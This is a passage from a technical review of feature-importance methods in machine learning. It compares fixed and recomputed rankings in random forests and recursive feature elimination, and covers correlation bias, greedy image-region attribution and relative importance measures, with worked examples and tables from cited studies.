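The best-known evidence for a fixed ranking concerns random forests. These models average many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows and limited at every split to a random sample of the columns. To reduce the number of features, an analyst drops the lowest-ranked ones, retrains the forest, and repeats. The analyst can use the first forest's ranking throughout or re-rank the features with each new forest, a method called recursive feature elimination.

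Svetnik, Liaw and colleagues (2004), in *Application of Breiman's Random Forest to Modeling Structure-Activity Relationships of Pharmaceutical Molecules*, compared keeping the original ranking with recomputing it as features are removed. They used data from drug research, where the task is to predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure, and the original ranking did better. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, knew of no other comparison. They objected that the study used real data without considering correlated predictors and that no simulations confirmed its result. Their own simulations favoured recomputing.

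The result nevertheless shaped common practice. The ready-made random forest functions in caret use only the first ranking, and the manual cites the loss of performance that Svetnik and colleagues found when they recomputed at every step. The manual also notes that recomputing can help slightly when the first ranking is poor, as in linear models with highly collinear predictors. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* (2006) presents a method that drops a fifth of the genes at each step and also keeps the first ranking, citing the "severe overfitting" that Svetnik and colleagues had reported. Neither source reports its own test, so both choices rest on the one comparison from 2004.

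Three of the same researchers had already shown that a single ranking can be enough to discard most features with little effect on the error rate. In *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship Modeling Using Leo Breiman's Random Forest* (2003), Tong, Svetnik and Liaw predicted which of 186 drug compounds would be transported by P-glycoprotein, a protein that protects cells from foreign chemicals. They used 1,522 yes-or-no descriptors of each compound's structure. They ranked the descriptors once on each training set, then repeatedly dropped the lower half and retrained. The error rate stayed about the same down to 191 descriptors, one-eighth of the original number, and rose after that. They didn't try recomputing the ranking in this experiment, so doing so might have let them discard more descriptors.

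Keeping the original ranking does not make it stable. In nine real datasets, the gene-selection method usually chose fewer than 50 genes, and its error rates were comparable to those of random forests that used every gene. But when the researchers reran the procedure on random resamples of the data, few of the genes from the original list appeared in more than half of the reruns.

### A recursive run on 356,341 variables

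Darst, Malecki and Engelman (2018), in *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables*, tested recomputing on a much larger problem where the features that affected the outcome were known. Their data covered 202,919 SNPs (single-letter DNA differences) and 153,422 methylation sites (places where a chemical tag can attach to the DNA) in 680 people. The outcome was the change in blood triglycerides after treatment with a fictitious drug. The organisers who supplied the data had simulated this change so that five SNPs affected it, each only when a particular nearby methylation site was sufficiently free of tags.

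Darst and colleagues took their original ranking from a single forest of 8,000 trees. For the recursive ranking, they dropped the lowest-scoring 3% of variables, retrained the forest and rescored the remaining variables, repeating this through 324 forests in all. A variable's final rank depended on how long it stayed in the model.

| Chromosome of causal SNP | Simulated share of variation in outcome | Correlated SNPs | Rank in single forest | Rank after recursion |
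|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | Few | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 7.5% | Few | 13,480 | 766 |
| 8 | 10% | Most of the five | 50,218 | 333,504 |
| 10 | 2.5% | Many | 2,984 | 330,516 |
| 17 | 5% | Few, moderately correlated | 11,078 | 196,276 |

Recomputing the ranking raised the SNP on chromosome 6 and lowered the one on chromosome 1 only slightly, but the other three dropped sharply. Two of the causal methylation sites also dropped, from ranks 8,680 and 5,332 to ranks worse than 230,000.

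Darst and colleagues attribute the losses to correlation. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so they can replace one another in the trees, which lowers the importance of each. The recursion lowered the ranks of correlated neighbours, as they had hoped, and moved the top SNP's closest neighbour from 3rd place to 52nd. But it also lowered the ranks of causal SNPs that had many such neighbours.

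Correlation can't be the whole explanation. Each round removed 3% of the variables, so the chromosome 10 SNP's final rank of 330,516 means that it was removed in the third round. It was in the top 1% of the first forest but the bottom 3% of the third, after only the lowest-scoring 6% of variables had been removed. Its neighbours had been present from the start, so they had already diluted its first score. The two methylation sites had no close neighbours, since their squared correlation with every other variable was below 0.04.

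Noise probably contributed. The first forest explained none of the variation in people it hadn't been trained on, which suggests that most of its scores contained very little signal. Permutation scores can also be negative, when shuffling a column happens to reduce the error, so a variable that the trees use often but with little benefit can rank near the top or the bottom. But Darst and colleagues ran both procedures a second time and got generally consistent results, which suggests that chance in growing the trees wasn't the only cause.

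An analyst who relied on the measured error would have preferred the recursive procedure, although it had eliminated three of the five causal SNPs by the twentieth forest. Each tree in a forest leaves out about a third of the people, who serve as a built-in test set. The error on them was 0.074 for the single forest and averaged 0.059 over the 324 forests of the recursion. Some of that improvement may be real, since a forest can benefit from losing hundreds of thousands of useless columns. But *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* points out that this error is biased downwards when the same data have guided the elimination.

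The recursion also took much longer, about 148 hours compared with about 6 for the single forest. In that time, Darst and colleagues could have grown about 24 full forests and averaged their scores, reducing the noise from tree-growing to about a fifth of a single forest's. Their study used only one simulated dataset with five causal SNPs, and they say that more variables with strong effects would make the test more conclusive.

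### Scores that cannot change

Some rankings stay the same no matter which features are removed, because the analyst scores each feature separately. For example, the correlation between a gene's activity and a patient's survival depends only on those two columns of data, so deleting every other gene doesn't change it. In the notation used earlier, such a score is u({i}) − u(∅), the feature's own dividend, so the interaction identity subtracts nothing from it.

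This stability does not show whether features are redundant. Two identical columns get the same score, and removing one leaves the other's score unchanged, even though the model never needed both. In the backup model, x₁ and x₂ have one-at-a-time scores of 3 and 2, although x₂ adds nothing while x₁ is present.

*Recursive Feature Elimination*, a textbook chapter on backward selection, suggests that random forest scores might rank predictors better than scores computed one predictor at a time, because the forest uses all the predictors together and can account for interactions. The chapter compared the two rankings on Parkinson's disease data, and the resulting models performed about equally well, given the noise. Performance fell faster under the one-at-a-time ranking as predictors were removed.

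Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, show that such a ranking may reveal little about which features a model needs. Earlier studies had each listed genes that predicted survival in breast cancer, but the lists had almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed one study's data, which covered 5,852 genes in 96 patients. Like the original researchers, they ranked the genes by their correlation with whether the patient stayed free of metastases for more than five years. They then built one classifier from the top 70 genes, another from genes 71 to 140, and so on down the list.

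Seven of the lower groups predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 genes did, including one made up of the genes ranked 701 to 770. The test set had only 19 patients, so a single error changes the error rate by five percentage points. But in more than 70% of 1,000 random divisions of the patients, at least one lower group also matched or beat the top 70.

This result is mixed for the original ranking. The lower-ranked genes kept their scores after the top ones were removed, and they could predict the outcome without them. But the ranking failed the most practical test of a score, which is whether it predicts the effect of the next removal. The top 70 genes looked the most important, yet removing them often made predictions no worse.

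Ein-Dor and colleagues also measured how much the ranking depends on the choice of patients. When they drew two sets of 77 patients from the 96, the two top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average, even though at least 58 patients were in both sets. Resampling with repeats, which better imitates independent groups of patients, reduced the overlap to 12.2. The correlations of the leading genes were between 0.3 and 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.1. If two genes have true correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 and their errors are independent, the weaker one will rank higher about 36% of the time.

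Importance rankings can be unstable even when no features are removed, so a newly estimated ranking is not necessarily a correction of the old one. The original ranking has the same problem, since it is only one of many that the same method could have produced. Keeping it avoids new errors but retains the ones it already has.

### What weakest-first removal leaves untested

Svetnik, Tong and Darst and their colleagues, like the gene-selection study, all removed the weakest features first, so their results barely test whether a ranking holds after its top feature is removed. In the backup model with c = 0.5, x₂ has the lowest leave-one-out score. If x₂ is removed, x₁ still ranks ahead of x₃, but removing x₁ reverses the order of x₂ and x₃.

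Most of these studies also judged a ranking by the accuracy of the models built from it. Accuracy depends much more on which features are kept than on how they are ordered. A fixed ranking that separates useful features from useless ones can therefore produce the most accurate models even if it misplaces many of the features in between.

Ein-Dor and colleagues removed the top-ranked features and retrained on the rest, but this couldn't have changed the remaining features' scores, because those scores didn't depend on the other features. Their experiment therefore supports no conclusion about scores that do, such as permutation importance or Shapley values. Darst and colleagues used scores of that kind, but they didn't remove the strongest SNP in their first forest until about 20 variables remained, so they computed almost no scores without it.

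## The case for recomputing the scores after each removal

The second view is that a ranking is no longer valid once a feature is removed. The interaction identity shows why the old scores may be wrong for the smaller set. Someone choosing the next feature to drop needs accurate scores for the features that remain, and the direct way to get them is to recompute them.

### Recursive feature elimination

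Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, built a selection method on this idea. They wanted small sets of genes that could tell one type of cancer from another. Their model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted gene activities and places the boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. Their method, **recursive feature elimination** (RFE), is a loop:

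1. Train the SVM on the genes still in the set.
2. Score each gene by the square of its weight.
3. Remove the gene with the lowest score.
4. Repeat until no genes remain.

A gene's squared weight estimates how much the SVM's training objective would worsen if that gene alone were removed. Guyon and colleagues point out that these estimates become unreliable when several genes are removed at once, and getting from thousands of genes to a handful requires removing many. Rescoring after each removal replaces one large removal with a series of small ones, each with its own estimate, and the gene removed last ranks first.

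The retraining in step 1 is essential, because the scores are squared weights and only a new SVM can change the weights.

Guyon and colleagues tested RFE on telling apart two types of leukaemia, using data on 7,129 genes from 38 training patients and 34 test patients. To save time, they removed about half of the genes in each round. An SVM that used the last eight genes classified all 34 test patients correctly. The same kind of SVM classified 31 correctly with the top eight genes from a correlation ranking, and its best result with that ranking was 33, using 64 genes. For sets of 16 genes or fewer, the two methods shared at most a quarter of their genes. The top genes in the correlation ranking largely repeated one another, whereas RFE kept genes that complemented each other.

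This comparison is weaker evidence for rescoring than it looks, because RFE differed from the correlation ranking both in scoring genes jointly and in rescoring them after each removal. Ranking the genes once by their weights in the first SVM would have separated the two effects.

### Correlation bias

The reason to rescore is clearer for random forests. In 2011 Toloşi and Lengauer described **correlation bias** in random forest importance scores. Correlated features can all score lower than a feature that predicts the outcome less well, and their scores fall further as the group grows. When the analyst shuffles one feature in the group, the model can still use the others, so the error barely rises.

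Gregorutti and colleagues derived the size of this effect for permutation importance. Let f be the best possible prediction of the outcome Y, and let X₍ⱼ₎ be the input after an independent draw X′ⱼ replaces feature Xⱼ, as shuffling does. The importance of Xⱼ is the rise in squared error:

I(Xⱼ) = E[(Y − f(X₍ⱼ₎))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

Suppose that Y is a sum of separate functions fⱼ(Xⱼ) plus noise that averages zero for every input. The derivation then takes three steps:

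1. Write Y − f(X₍ⱼ₎) as the noise plus f(X) − f(X₍ⱼ₎). The noise is unrelated to that difference, so the two contribute separately to the squared error. The noise term cancels, and I(Xⱼ) = E[(f(X) − f(X₍ⱼ₎))²].
2. Only feature j has changed and f is a sum, so the difference is just fⱼ(Xⱼ) − fⱼ(X′ⱼ).
3. Xⱼ and X′ⱼ are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected square of that difference is twice the variance of fⱼ(Xⱼ).

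If the features and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, each fⱼ is a straight line with slope αⱼ, the ordinary regression coefficient. The importance is then

I(Xⱼ) = 2αⱼ² Var(Xⱼ)

Correlation between features enters only through the coefficients. These are α = C⁻¹τ, where C holds the features' covariances with one another and τ holds their covariances with the outcome. For two features with variance 1 and correlation c, the second coefficient is

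α₂ = (τ₂ − cτ₁) / (1 − c²)

The regression subtracts cτ₁, the part of the second feature's link to the outcome that the first feature accounts for. Retraining without the first feature removes this term, and α₂ becomes τ₂.

### A worked example

Take three features and an outcome, all with variance 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and X₃ is independent of both.

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
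| Correlation with the outcome | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient with all three present | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Importance with all three present | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Importance with X₁ masked, model unchanged | – | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Importance after retraining without X₁ | – | 0.98 | 0.18 |

In the original ranking, X₂ comes last, with a third of the score of X₃. Dropping X₁ and refitting the model raises the coefficient of X₂ from 0.17 to 0.7 and its importance from 0.06 to 0.98, more than five times that of X₃. An analyst who removed X₁ without recomputing the scores would have treated X₃ as the most important remaining feature.

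The order also reverses, though by much less, if the analyst masks X₁ and keeps the model. Masking leaves the missing term α₁X₁ in the error. Because the two features are correlated, shuffling X₂ adds an error that tends to have the same sign, so the importance of X₂ is 2α₂² + 2cα₁α₂, or 0.06 + 0.18 before rounding. The second term arises because the features interact in the squared error, even though the model's output is additive.

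Scores from different rounds are not comparable. X₂ scores 0.98 without X₁, higher than X₁'s original score of 0.89, even though X₁ is the better predictor. X₁ would score 1.28 on its own, but its original score was lower because X₂ shared the credit.

If X₂'s correlation with the outcome in this example were 0.64 instead of 0.7, the subtraction would cancel it exactly, and X₂ would have zero importance, the same as a column of pure noise. After retraining without X₁, the importance of X₂ would be 0.82.

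Correlation lowers importance scores more in larger groups of features. If p features share a correlation c and each has a covariance τ₀ with the outcome, every coefficient is τ₀ / (1 − c + pc). The importance score is proportional to the square of this coefficient, so when c is 0.9, a feature in a group of 15 scores almost nine times lower than an equally predictive feature in a group of five.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two features each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and −0.5 with each other, both score 1.28, because the model uses each one to cancel out the irrelevant part of the other. When the model is retrained without one, the other's score falls to 0.32. Recomputing the scores can therefore lower a feature's rank as well as raise it.

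The formula describes the ideal prediction, which a real forest only approximates. When Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests on simulated Gaussian data with 2 to 62 correlated features, the average scores followed the predicted curve. Nobody had proved that this would happen, because the existing proofs assumed independent features.

### Recursive and fixed rankings compared

Gregorutti and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the leukaemia study. They eliminated features from random forests, weakest first, either keeping the original ranking throughout or recomputing permutation scores after every removal. They averaged the original ranking over 20 forests, so its failures can't be due to noise from growing a single forest. The table gives the average error on new data over 100 runs of each design, both for models with five features and for models of the size that had the lowest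 validation error. The errors are misclassification rates, except in the last row, where they are mean squared errors.

| Simulated data | Five features, recomputed | Five features, fixed | Best size, recomputed | Best size, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 useful features with little correlation, among 200 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| 3 large correlated blocks, one of them irrelevant, 250 features | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
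| 4 correlated blocks and 10 independent useful features, among 500 | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.154 | 0.159 |
| 20 blocks of 40, one useful feature in each | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.418 | 0.410 |
| 6 correlated groups of unequal size, plus 50 irrelevant features | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

Recomputing was clearly better in three of the five designs, but only for models with few features. It made little difference where correlations were weak, or where the problem was so hard that both methods did little better than guessing. At each method's best size, the two performed about equally well in all five designs, because a large enough set contains the necessary features however they are ranked. The best size could still differ between methods. In the second design, the fixed ranking selected around 60 features and the recomputed ranking selected fewer than 20.

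The fixed ranking failed in the way the formula predicts. In the last design, all the useful features were equally predictive, but the fixed ranking mostly placed features from the groups of five first, so too few were selected from the groups of 15. In the third design, it tended to place independent features ahead of correlated ones that predicted the outcome better.

The gap was widest on real data. The Landsat dataset records the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels in four spectral bands, 36 features in all, and the task is to identify the type of ground at the central pixel. With five features, the error was 13% for the recomputed ranking and 48% for the fixed one. In 100 runs, the fixed ranking never placed any of one band's nine features in its top ten, while the recomputed ranking placed that band's central pixel there 54 times.

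These results are better evidence on correlated features than the 2004 comparison by Svetnik and colleagues, because Gregorutti and colleagues controlled the correlations in their simulations and knew which features were useful. But the results don't show that an analyst should rescore from the start. Gregorutti and colleagues observe that updating the scores matters most in the last steps, after most of the irrelevant features are gone, so they suggest starting with a fixed ranking and switching to a recursive one at the end. That approach would also have avoided much of the damage in the study by Darst and colleagues.

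Later work supports rescoring less than its citations imply. *A model-free feature selection technique of feature screening and random forest based recursive elimination* (Xia and Yang, 2023) justifies rescoring by citing the Svetnik comparison, which found the opposite. The paper also proves that its method selects exactly the relevant features as the sample grows. The proof relies on the scores of irrelevant features shrinking to zero while those of relevant features don't. Under that condition, a single ranking would separate the two groups just as well, so the theorem isn't evidence for rescoring.

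Their simulations show a practical weakness of plain RFE, since rescoring alone doesn't determine when to stop removing features. With 100 samples and 500 features, of which five were relevant, plain RFE kept 286 features on average. Testing each feature individually and discarding most of them before the recursion reduced this to nine, but the share of relevant features found fell from 95% to 72%.

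### Scoring image regions in the light of those already chosen

An analyst who wants to explain an existing model can't retrain it, but can still rescore. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, do this for images with a method called LIMA. They divide an image into about 49 regions and build up a set S by **greedy selection**, which means adding whichever region raises an objective most, given the regions already in S. The order of selection is the ranking. The objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

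- **consistency** (weight 20): how closely the model's internal representation of the image matches the target class when only S is visible
- **collaboration** (weight 5): 1 minus the same match when S is hidden and the rest is visible
- **confidence** (weight 0.05): how concentrated the model's predicted probabilities are when only S is visible
- **effectiveness** (weight 0.01): how different each region in S is from the one most similar to it, which discourages near-duplicates

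Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value possible with the same number of regions if the objective meets two conditions. Adding a region must never lower the objective, and the objective must have **diminishing returns**, meaning that a region adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it.

Diminishing returns also mean that a feature's gain can only stay the same or grow as other features are removed, so every recomputed leave-one-out score is at least as high as the original. The backup model, max(3x₁, 2x₂) + c·x₃, behaves this way, but the joint model, 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃, doesn't, because x₂ adds nothing without x₁.

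Chen and colleagues prove that their objective meets both conditions, but they assume that each region is small and that each one added helps the explanation. Their measurements show that the second assumption can fail. In some images, revealing one more region lowered the model's score for the correct class by more than 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover those images. This happened more often in images that the model had misclassified.

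The next table compares LIMA with methods that score every region once, using ImageBind, a model that links images to text and other kinds of data. The deletion score is the model's average output as regions are removed, strongest first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average output as regions are added in the same order, so higher is better. RISE, one of the methods in the table, hides random parts of the image many times and averages the results.

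| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.141 | 0.558 |
| RISE | 0.153 | 0.470 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.374 | 0.471 |
| LIMA, collaboration term only | 0.103 | 0.560 |
| LIMA, all terms, faster search | 0.128 | 0.746 |
| LIMA, all terms, full greedy search | 0.126 | 0.810 |

The fourth row, which uses the collaboration term alone, is the most directly relevant to what happens when dominant features are removed. Each step selects the region whose removal does the most further damage once all the previously chosen regions are hidden. This amounts to removing the strongest remaining region and rescoring the rest each time, without changing the model. The resulting deletion score is lower than that of every method in the table that ranked the regions only once.

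Some of this success is to be expected, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the deletion score measures. Rescoring can also improve a deletion curve even when the original scores were exactly right, as with the backup model described earlier. The results are less favourable on a test that correlates the scores of masked regions with the drop in output that masking them causes, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. On ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, LIMA had the best insertion score, 0.654, but reached only 0.420 on this test, against 0.581 for HSIC-Attribution, which scores the regions once.

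LIMA's full search took 32 seconds because it rescored every remaining region at each step. Its faster search also fills the ranking from the bottom, placing a region with a low current gain there in each round. When it always chose the region with the lowest gain, the time halved, but insertion fell from 0.810 to 0.645 and deletion rose from 0.126 to 0.205. Choosing more carefully among the eight lowest took 20 seconds and recovered much of the loss. Some regions with low gains early in the search evidently mattered later, so fixing their ranks too soon worsened the scores.

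### When the strongest feature goes

RFE recomputes the scores after removing the weakest feature, so its ranking is a poor guide to which features matter once the strongest is removed. In the worked example with three Gaussian features, RFE drops X₂ first, because it has the lowest score, and then X₃. Its final order is X₁, X₃, X₂, the same as the original ranking. That order is correct for pruning, since X₁ and X₃ together explain 73% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 65% for X₁ and X₂. But if X₁ becomes unavailable, the order still places X₃ ahead of X₂, even though X₃ explains only 9% of the variance on its own and X₂ explains 49%.

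In that case, the relevant scores come from retraining without X₁, and RFE never computes them. Rescoring is useful only when it is done on the set of features the analyst will have.

Weakest-first elimination sometimes removes a feature that would have ranked first without its correlated partner. Gregorutti and colleagues give an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.9 and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, alongside four independent features with a covariance of 0.6. By the formula, the correlated features start at 0.27 each and the independent ones at 0.72. Once the irrelevant features are gone, RFE removes one of the correlated features as the weakest left, and the other rises to 0.98, moving from fifth in the fixed ranking to first. The worked example shows the same change, but here it happened only because the correlation had lowered both features' scores enough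 for one of them to rank last.

An analyst who has lost one known feature needs only one new round of scoring, not a full recursion. The objections about noise and computing time are much weaker for one round than for hundreds. Under the earlier rule for a fixed computing budget, splitting the runs between two rounds is worthwhile when a score shifts by more than one standard error of the original estimate. In the worked example, X₂ shifts by 0.92.

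Repeatedly removing the most important features and retraining the model each time is a harder test, because each round depends on the one before. The Recursive ROAR benchmark provides this test, but RFE and LIMA do not.

### What a greedy path misses

A recursive procedure tries only one sequence of feature sets, and it can remove a feature either because the feature was useless or because another feature in the set provided much the same information. The final ranking doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

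*Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) compares recursive feature elimination (RFE) with five methods that try to find every relevant feature, using simulated and real data on genes. Its version of RFE removed a tenth of the features at a time and recomputed the scores at each step. In one simulation, three hidden variables determined the outcome, and the data contained either 10 or 50 noisy copies of each among 5,000 features.

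With 10 copies, RFE and the other methods each found about 60% of the relevant features. With 50 copies, RFE found 7%, while Boruta, which keeps features that score higher than shuffled versions of the features, found 79%. RFE's median false discovery rate was zero in both cases, and its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other methods. It had chosen good features and discarded dozens of others that carried similar information.

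The features that remain can be close to arbitrary. Degenhardt and colleagues also predicted the sex of newborns from chemical tags on their DNA, using two separate groups of children. RFE selected two DNA positions in each group, with no overlap between the groups, although the X chromosome had hundreds of informative positions. The overlap for the other methods was about 85%. The study did not test RFE with a fixed ranking, so the instability may come from RFE being designed to keep as few features as possible rather than from rescoring.

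The two chosen positions may be enough for a cheap diagnostic test, but the result is nearly useless for deciding what to use if those two measurements fail, because the best substitutes are among the features that RFE discarded. RFE could have removed these substitutes at any stage, depending on which of their near-duplicates were still present, so to find them the analyst has to restore the discarded features, remove the two chosen positions and score again.

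Greedy searches can also miss features that matter only in combination. Take f = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and masked inputs set to 0. The best single feature is x₁, which gives an output of 2, and the best pair is x₂ and x₃, which gives 5. A search that adds features starts with x₁, and the output stays at 2 when it adds a second. A search that removes features drops x₁ first, because that lowers the output by 2, whereas dropping x₂ or x₃ would lower it by 5. This leaves the best pair, but once the search removes one of the two, the output falls to 0.

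Both searches rescore at every step, so more rescoring wouldn't help. The best pair doesn't include the best single feature, but the top two features in any ranking, fixed or recomputed, must include the top one. So no ranking of these three features can give the best set at both sizes.

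## The case that importance is always relative to the features present

In the model f = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃, adding x₂ raises the output by 5 when x₃ is present and by 0 when x₃ is absent. On the third view, these two numbers don't conflict, because each is the importance of x₂ given a particular set of other features. The view holds that x₂ has no importance score independent of the other features present, so there is no such score that removing x₃ could make inaccurate.

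On this view, both the original and the recomputed scores are therefore valid, but analysts should report which features were present for each. The claim "x₂ matters a great deal" is incomplete without "when x₃ is present". Averages over many feature sets, such as Shapley values and meta-attributions, need the same qualification because they depend on which features were available to form the sets.

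### Relative feature importance

König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, turn this idea into a score. To measure feature j relative to a set of variables G, the analyst keeps the model unchanged and replaces only the values of j. Each replacement X̃ⱼ comes from the distribution that Xⱼ has when the variables in G take their observed values. Apart from that link through G, it is unrelated to the outcome Y and the other features. The score is the resulting rise in average loss:

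RFIⱼ(G) = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X_R))] − E[L(Y, f(Xⱼ, X_R))]

Here R is every input except j, and L is a loss such as squared error. When G is empty, the replacement does not depend on any other variable, as in shuffling, and the score is permutation importance. When G contains all of R, the score is conditional importance, which measures only what j adds beyond the other inputs. The analyst can choose any set in between, and can also include variables that are not model inputs.

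König and colleagues prove two rules for reading the scores:

- If the score is not zero, the model's prediction responds to j. In the data, j is also linked to the outcome, or to features outside G, even once G is known.
- If adding variables N to G changes the score, j and N are dependent given G.

Neither rule works in reverse. A useful feature can score zero if the model fits poorly and ignores it. The link in the first rule also need not be to the outcome. Suppose two features are identical and unrelated to the outcome, and a model adds their difference to its prediction. The difference is always zero, so it doesn't affect the predictions until the analyst shuffles one of the two features. Both features therefore have positive permutation importance, purely because shuffling creates off-distribution inputs. A non-zero score has to come from a link to the outcome only when G contains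 every other input.

One of their simulations has three features and a variable C that the model never received. C affects the outcome directly and also affects X₂ and X₃. A linear regression on the three features gives them weights of 1.0, 1.17 and 0.67. The table shows the scores these settings imply under squared error.

| Feature | Link to the outcome | Permutation importance | Importance relative to C |
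|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Direct, unrelated to C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X₂ | Direct and through C | 5.44 | 2.33 |
| X₃ | Only through C | 1.11 | 0 |

All of X₃'s importance and more than half of X₂'s come from their links to C. Permutation importance alone would not have distinguished the three cases.

An analyst can do the same with a dominant feature that has been dropped. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, retraining without the dominant feature X₁ raised the importance of X₂ from 0.06 to 0.98. Relative to the missing X₁, the importance of X₂ in the retrained model is only 0.08, so its new importance comes almost entirely from acting as a proxy for X₁.

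Putting the dominant feature in G is different from removing it. In that example's original model, which still receives X₁, the importance of X₂ relative to X₁ is 0.02. Masking X₁ in the same model gives X₂ a score of 0.23. A complete label therefore includes the model, the set, and how the analyst treated the dominant feature.

### Holding part of the input fixed

The same approach works for a single prediction. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, sample inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on the real one and measure how much the output f varies. Their measure is the functional entropy, E[f log(f / E[f])], which is zero if the output never changes. It is hard to estimate, so they use an upper bound, half of

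E[(∇fᵀ Σ ∇f) / f]

where ∇f is the gradient and Σ is the covariance of the features. Each feature's score is its share of this quantity.

Sometimes only part of the input needs explaining. Their example is a body scan in which doctors are looking for a tumour in the stomach area, so there may be no reason to disturb the rest of the image. The analyst divides the input into a part a to explain and a part b to hold fixed, then samples only a, using the covariance that remains once b is known:

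Σ_aa − Σ_ab Σ_bb⁻¹ Σ_ba

If features *a* and *b* each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance in *a* that *b* does not linearly explain is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If *a* duplicates *b* exactly, no unexplained variance remains and *a* scores zero.

Gat and colleagues prove the bound for any fixed value of b. They also state a version that bounds the entropy of the whole input by an average over values of b, but this can't hold in general. If the output depends only on b, the average is zero while the entropy is positive. Scores for a with b held fixed contain no information about the importance of b.

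Holding the dominant feature at its real value does not remove it. To study its absence, the analyst would fix it at a neutral value instead, but the Gaussian formula then shifts the correlated features too. With a correlation of 0.8, lowering the fixed feature by 1 lowers the average of the other by 0.8. The new scores therefore apply to a different input, whereas ordinary masking leaves the other features unchanged.

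Their experiments tested scores for the whole input rather than a subset, but they show how much the assumed covariance matters. On small photographs, leaving out the covariance gave almost the same ranking as SmoothGradSQ, an older method that averages squared gradients, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Including it reduced the correlation to 0.13 for the same model and photographs.

**Conditional mutual information** measures the same kind of relative importance without assuming a Gaussian distribution. It is the amount that feature i reveals about Y once the features in S are known:

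I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S) = E[log p(Y | Xᵢ, X_S) − log p(Y | X_S)]

In the Gaussian example, X₂ on its own provides 0.49 bits of information about the outcome and X₃ provides 0.07. Given X₁, X₂ provides only 0.02 bits, while X₃ provides 0.21. X₃ gains because X₁ already explains much of the other variation. Whether X₂ is more informative than X₃ therefore depends on whether X₁ is present.

### A duplicate of the dominant feature

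Recent methods differ most on features that duplicate one another. Suppose the outcome is 2A + C + noise, where A, C and the noise are independent and each have variance 1, and B is an exact copy of A. Together, the features can predict 5 units of the outcome's variance, 4 through A or B and 1 through C.

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature relative to a small neighbourhood of strongly related features. Let U be the information the feature provides about the model's output given its neighbours, and J the information the feature and its neighbours provide together. The score is 2U / (U + J), which lies between 0 and 1. B adds nothing once A is known, so it scores zero. A also scores zero if B is in its neighbourhood.

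Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, start from the opposite aim, which is to show every measurement that carries the signal. Their method, DFI, has three steps:

1. Transform the features into independent hidden factors.
2. Score each factor by the variation in the prediction that depends on it.
3. Pass each factor's score back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each feature moves with that factor.

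Du and colleagues' example of exact duplicates uses a single factor for both copies and gives each copy full credit, 4 units here. Their formula for Gaussian features uses a different transformation, which gives each copy 2 units as the correlation between A and B approaches 1, so the total stays at 5. They accept that changing the transformation changes what DFI measures, and compare this to choosing a loss or baseline in other methods.

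Zhou and colleagues' correction for random forests removes every variable correlated with the one being scored. It then trains one forest with the scored variable and one without, and takes the difference in accuracy. Using explained variance instead of accuracy gives A and B a score of 4 each.

The last column of the table shows B's score after the analyst drops A and reruns the whole method. MCIR has its own scale, and the other rows are in units of explained variance.

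| Method | A | B | C | B without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with retraining | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DFI, Gaussian transformation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DFI, one factor for both copies | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forest correction | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

MCIR suits someone deciding whether to collect another measurement. A hospital that already records A can take B's score of zero as a reason not to pay for B. But the two zeros don't justify dropping both columns, which would lose 4 of the 5 predictable units. Sengupta and colleagues point out that statistical dependence can't show which of two exact copies is the original, so choosing one to keep requires outside information. C's score of 1 is also easy to misread, because any feature with no related neighbours scores 1 if it provides any information at all.

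DFI is more useful for an audit, such as a search for inputs that act as proxies for something else. A high score doesn't mean that a feature is indispensable, and Du and colleagues warn against using the scores to select features. In one of their simulations, the outcome is 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Their Gaussian formula gives X₁ 17 units and X₂ 8. X₂ adds nothing while X₁ is present and would explain 16 units without it, so its score of 8 doesn't match its contribution in either case.

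The random forest correction comes closest to measuring a feature's value as a replacement, which is why B's score is the same before and after A is removed. However, the correction assumes that every related feature has been removed. If the data contained a third copy, B would still be redundant after A was removed, but it would score 4. The correction addresses correlation bias by scoring each feature as if it had no substitutes, which may not be true for an analyst who has removed only one feature.

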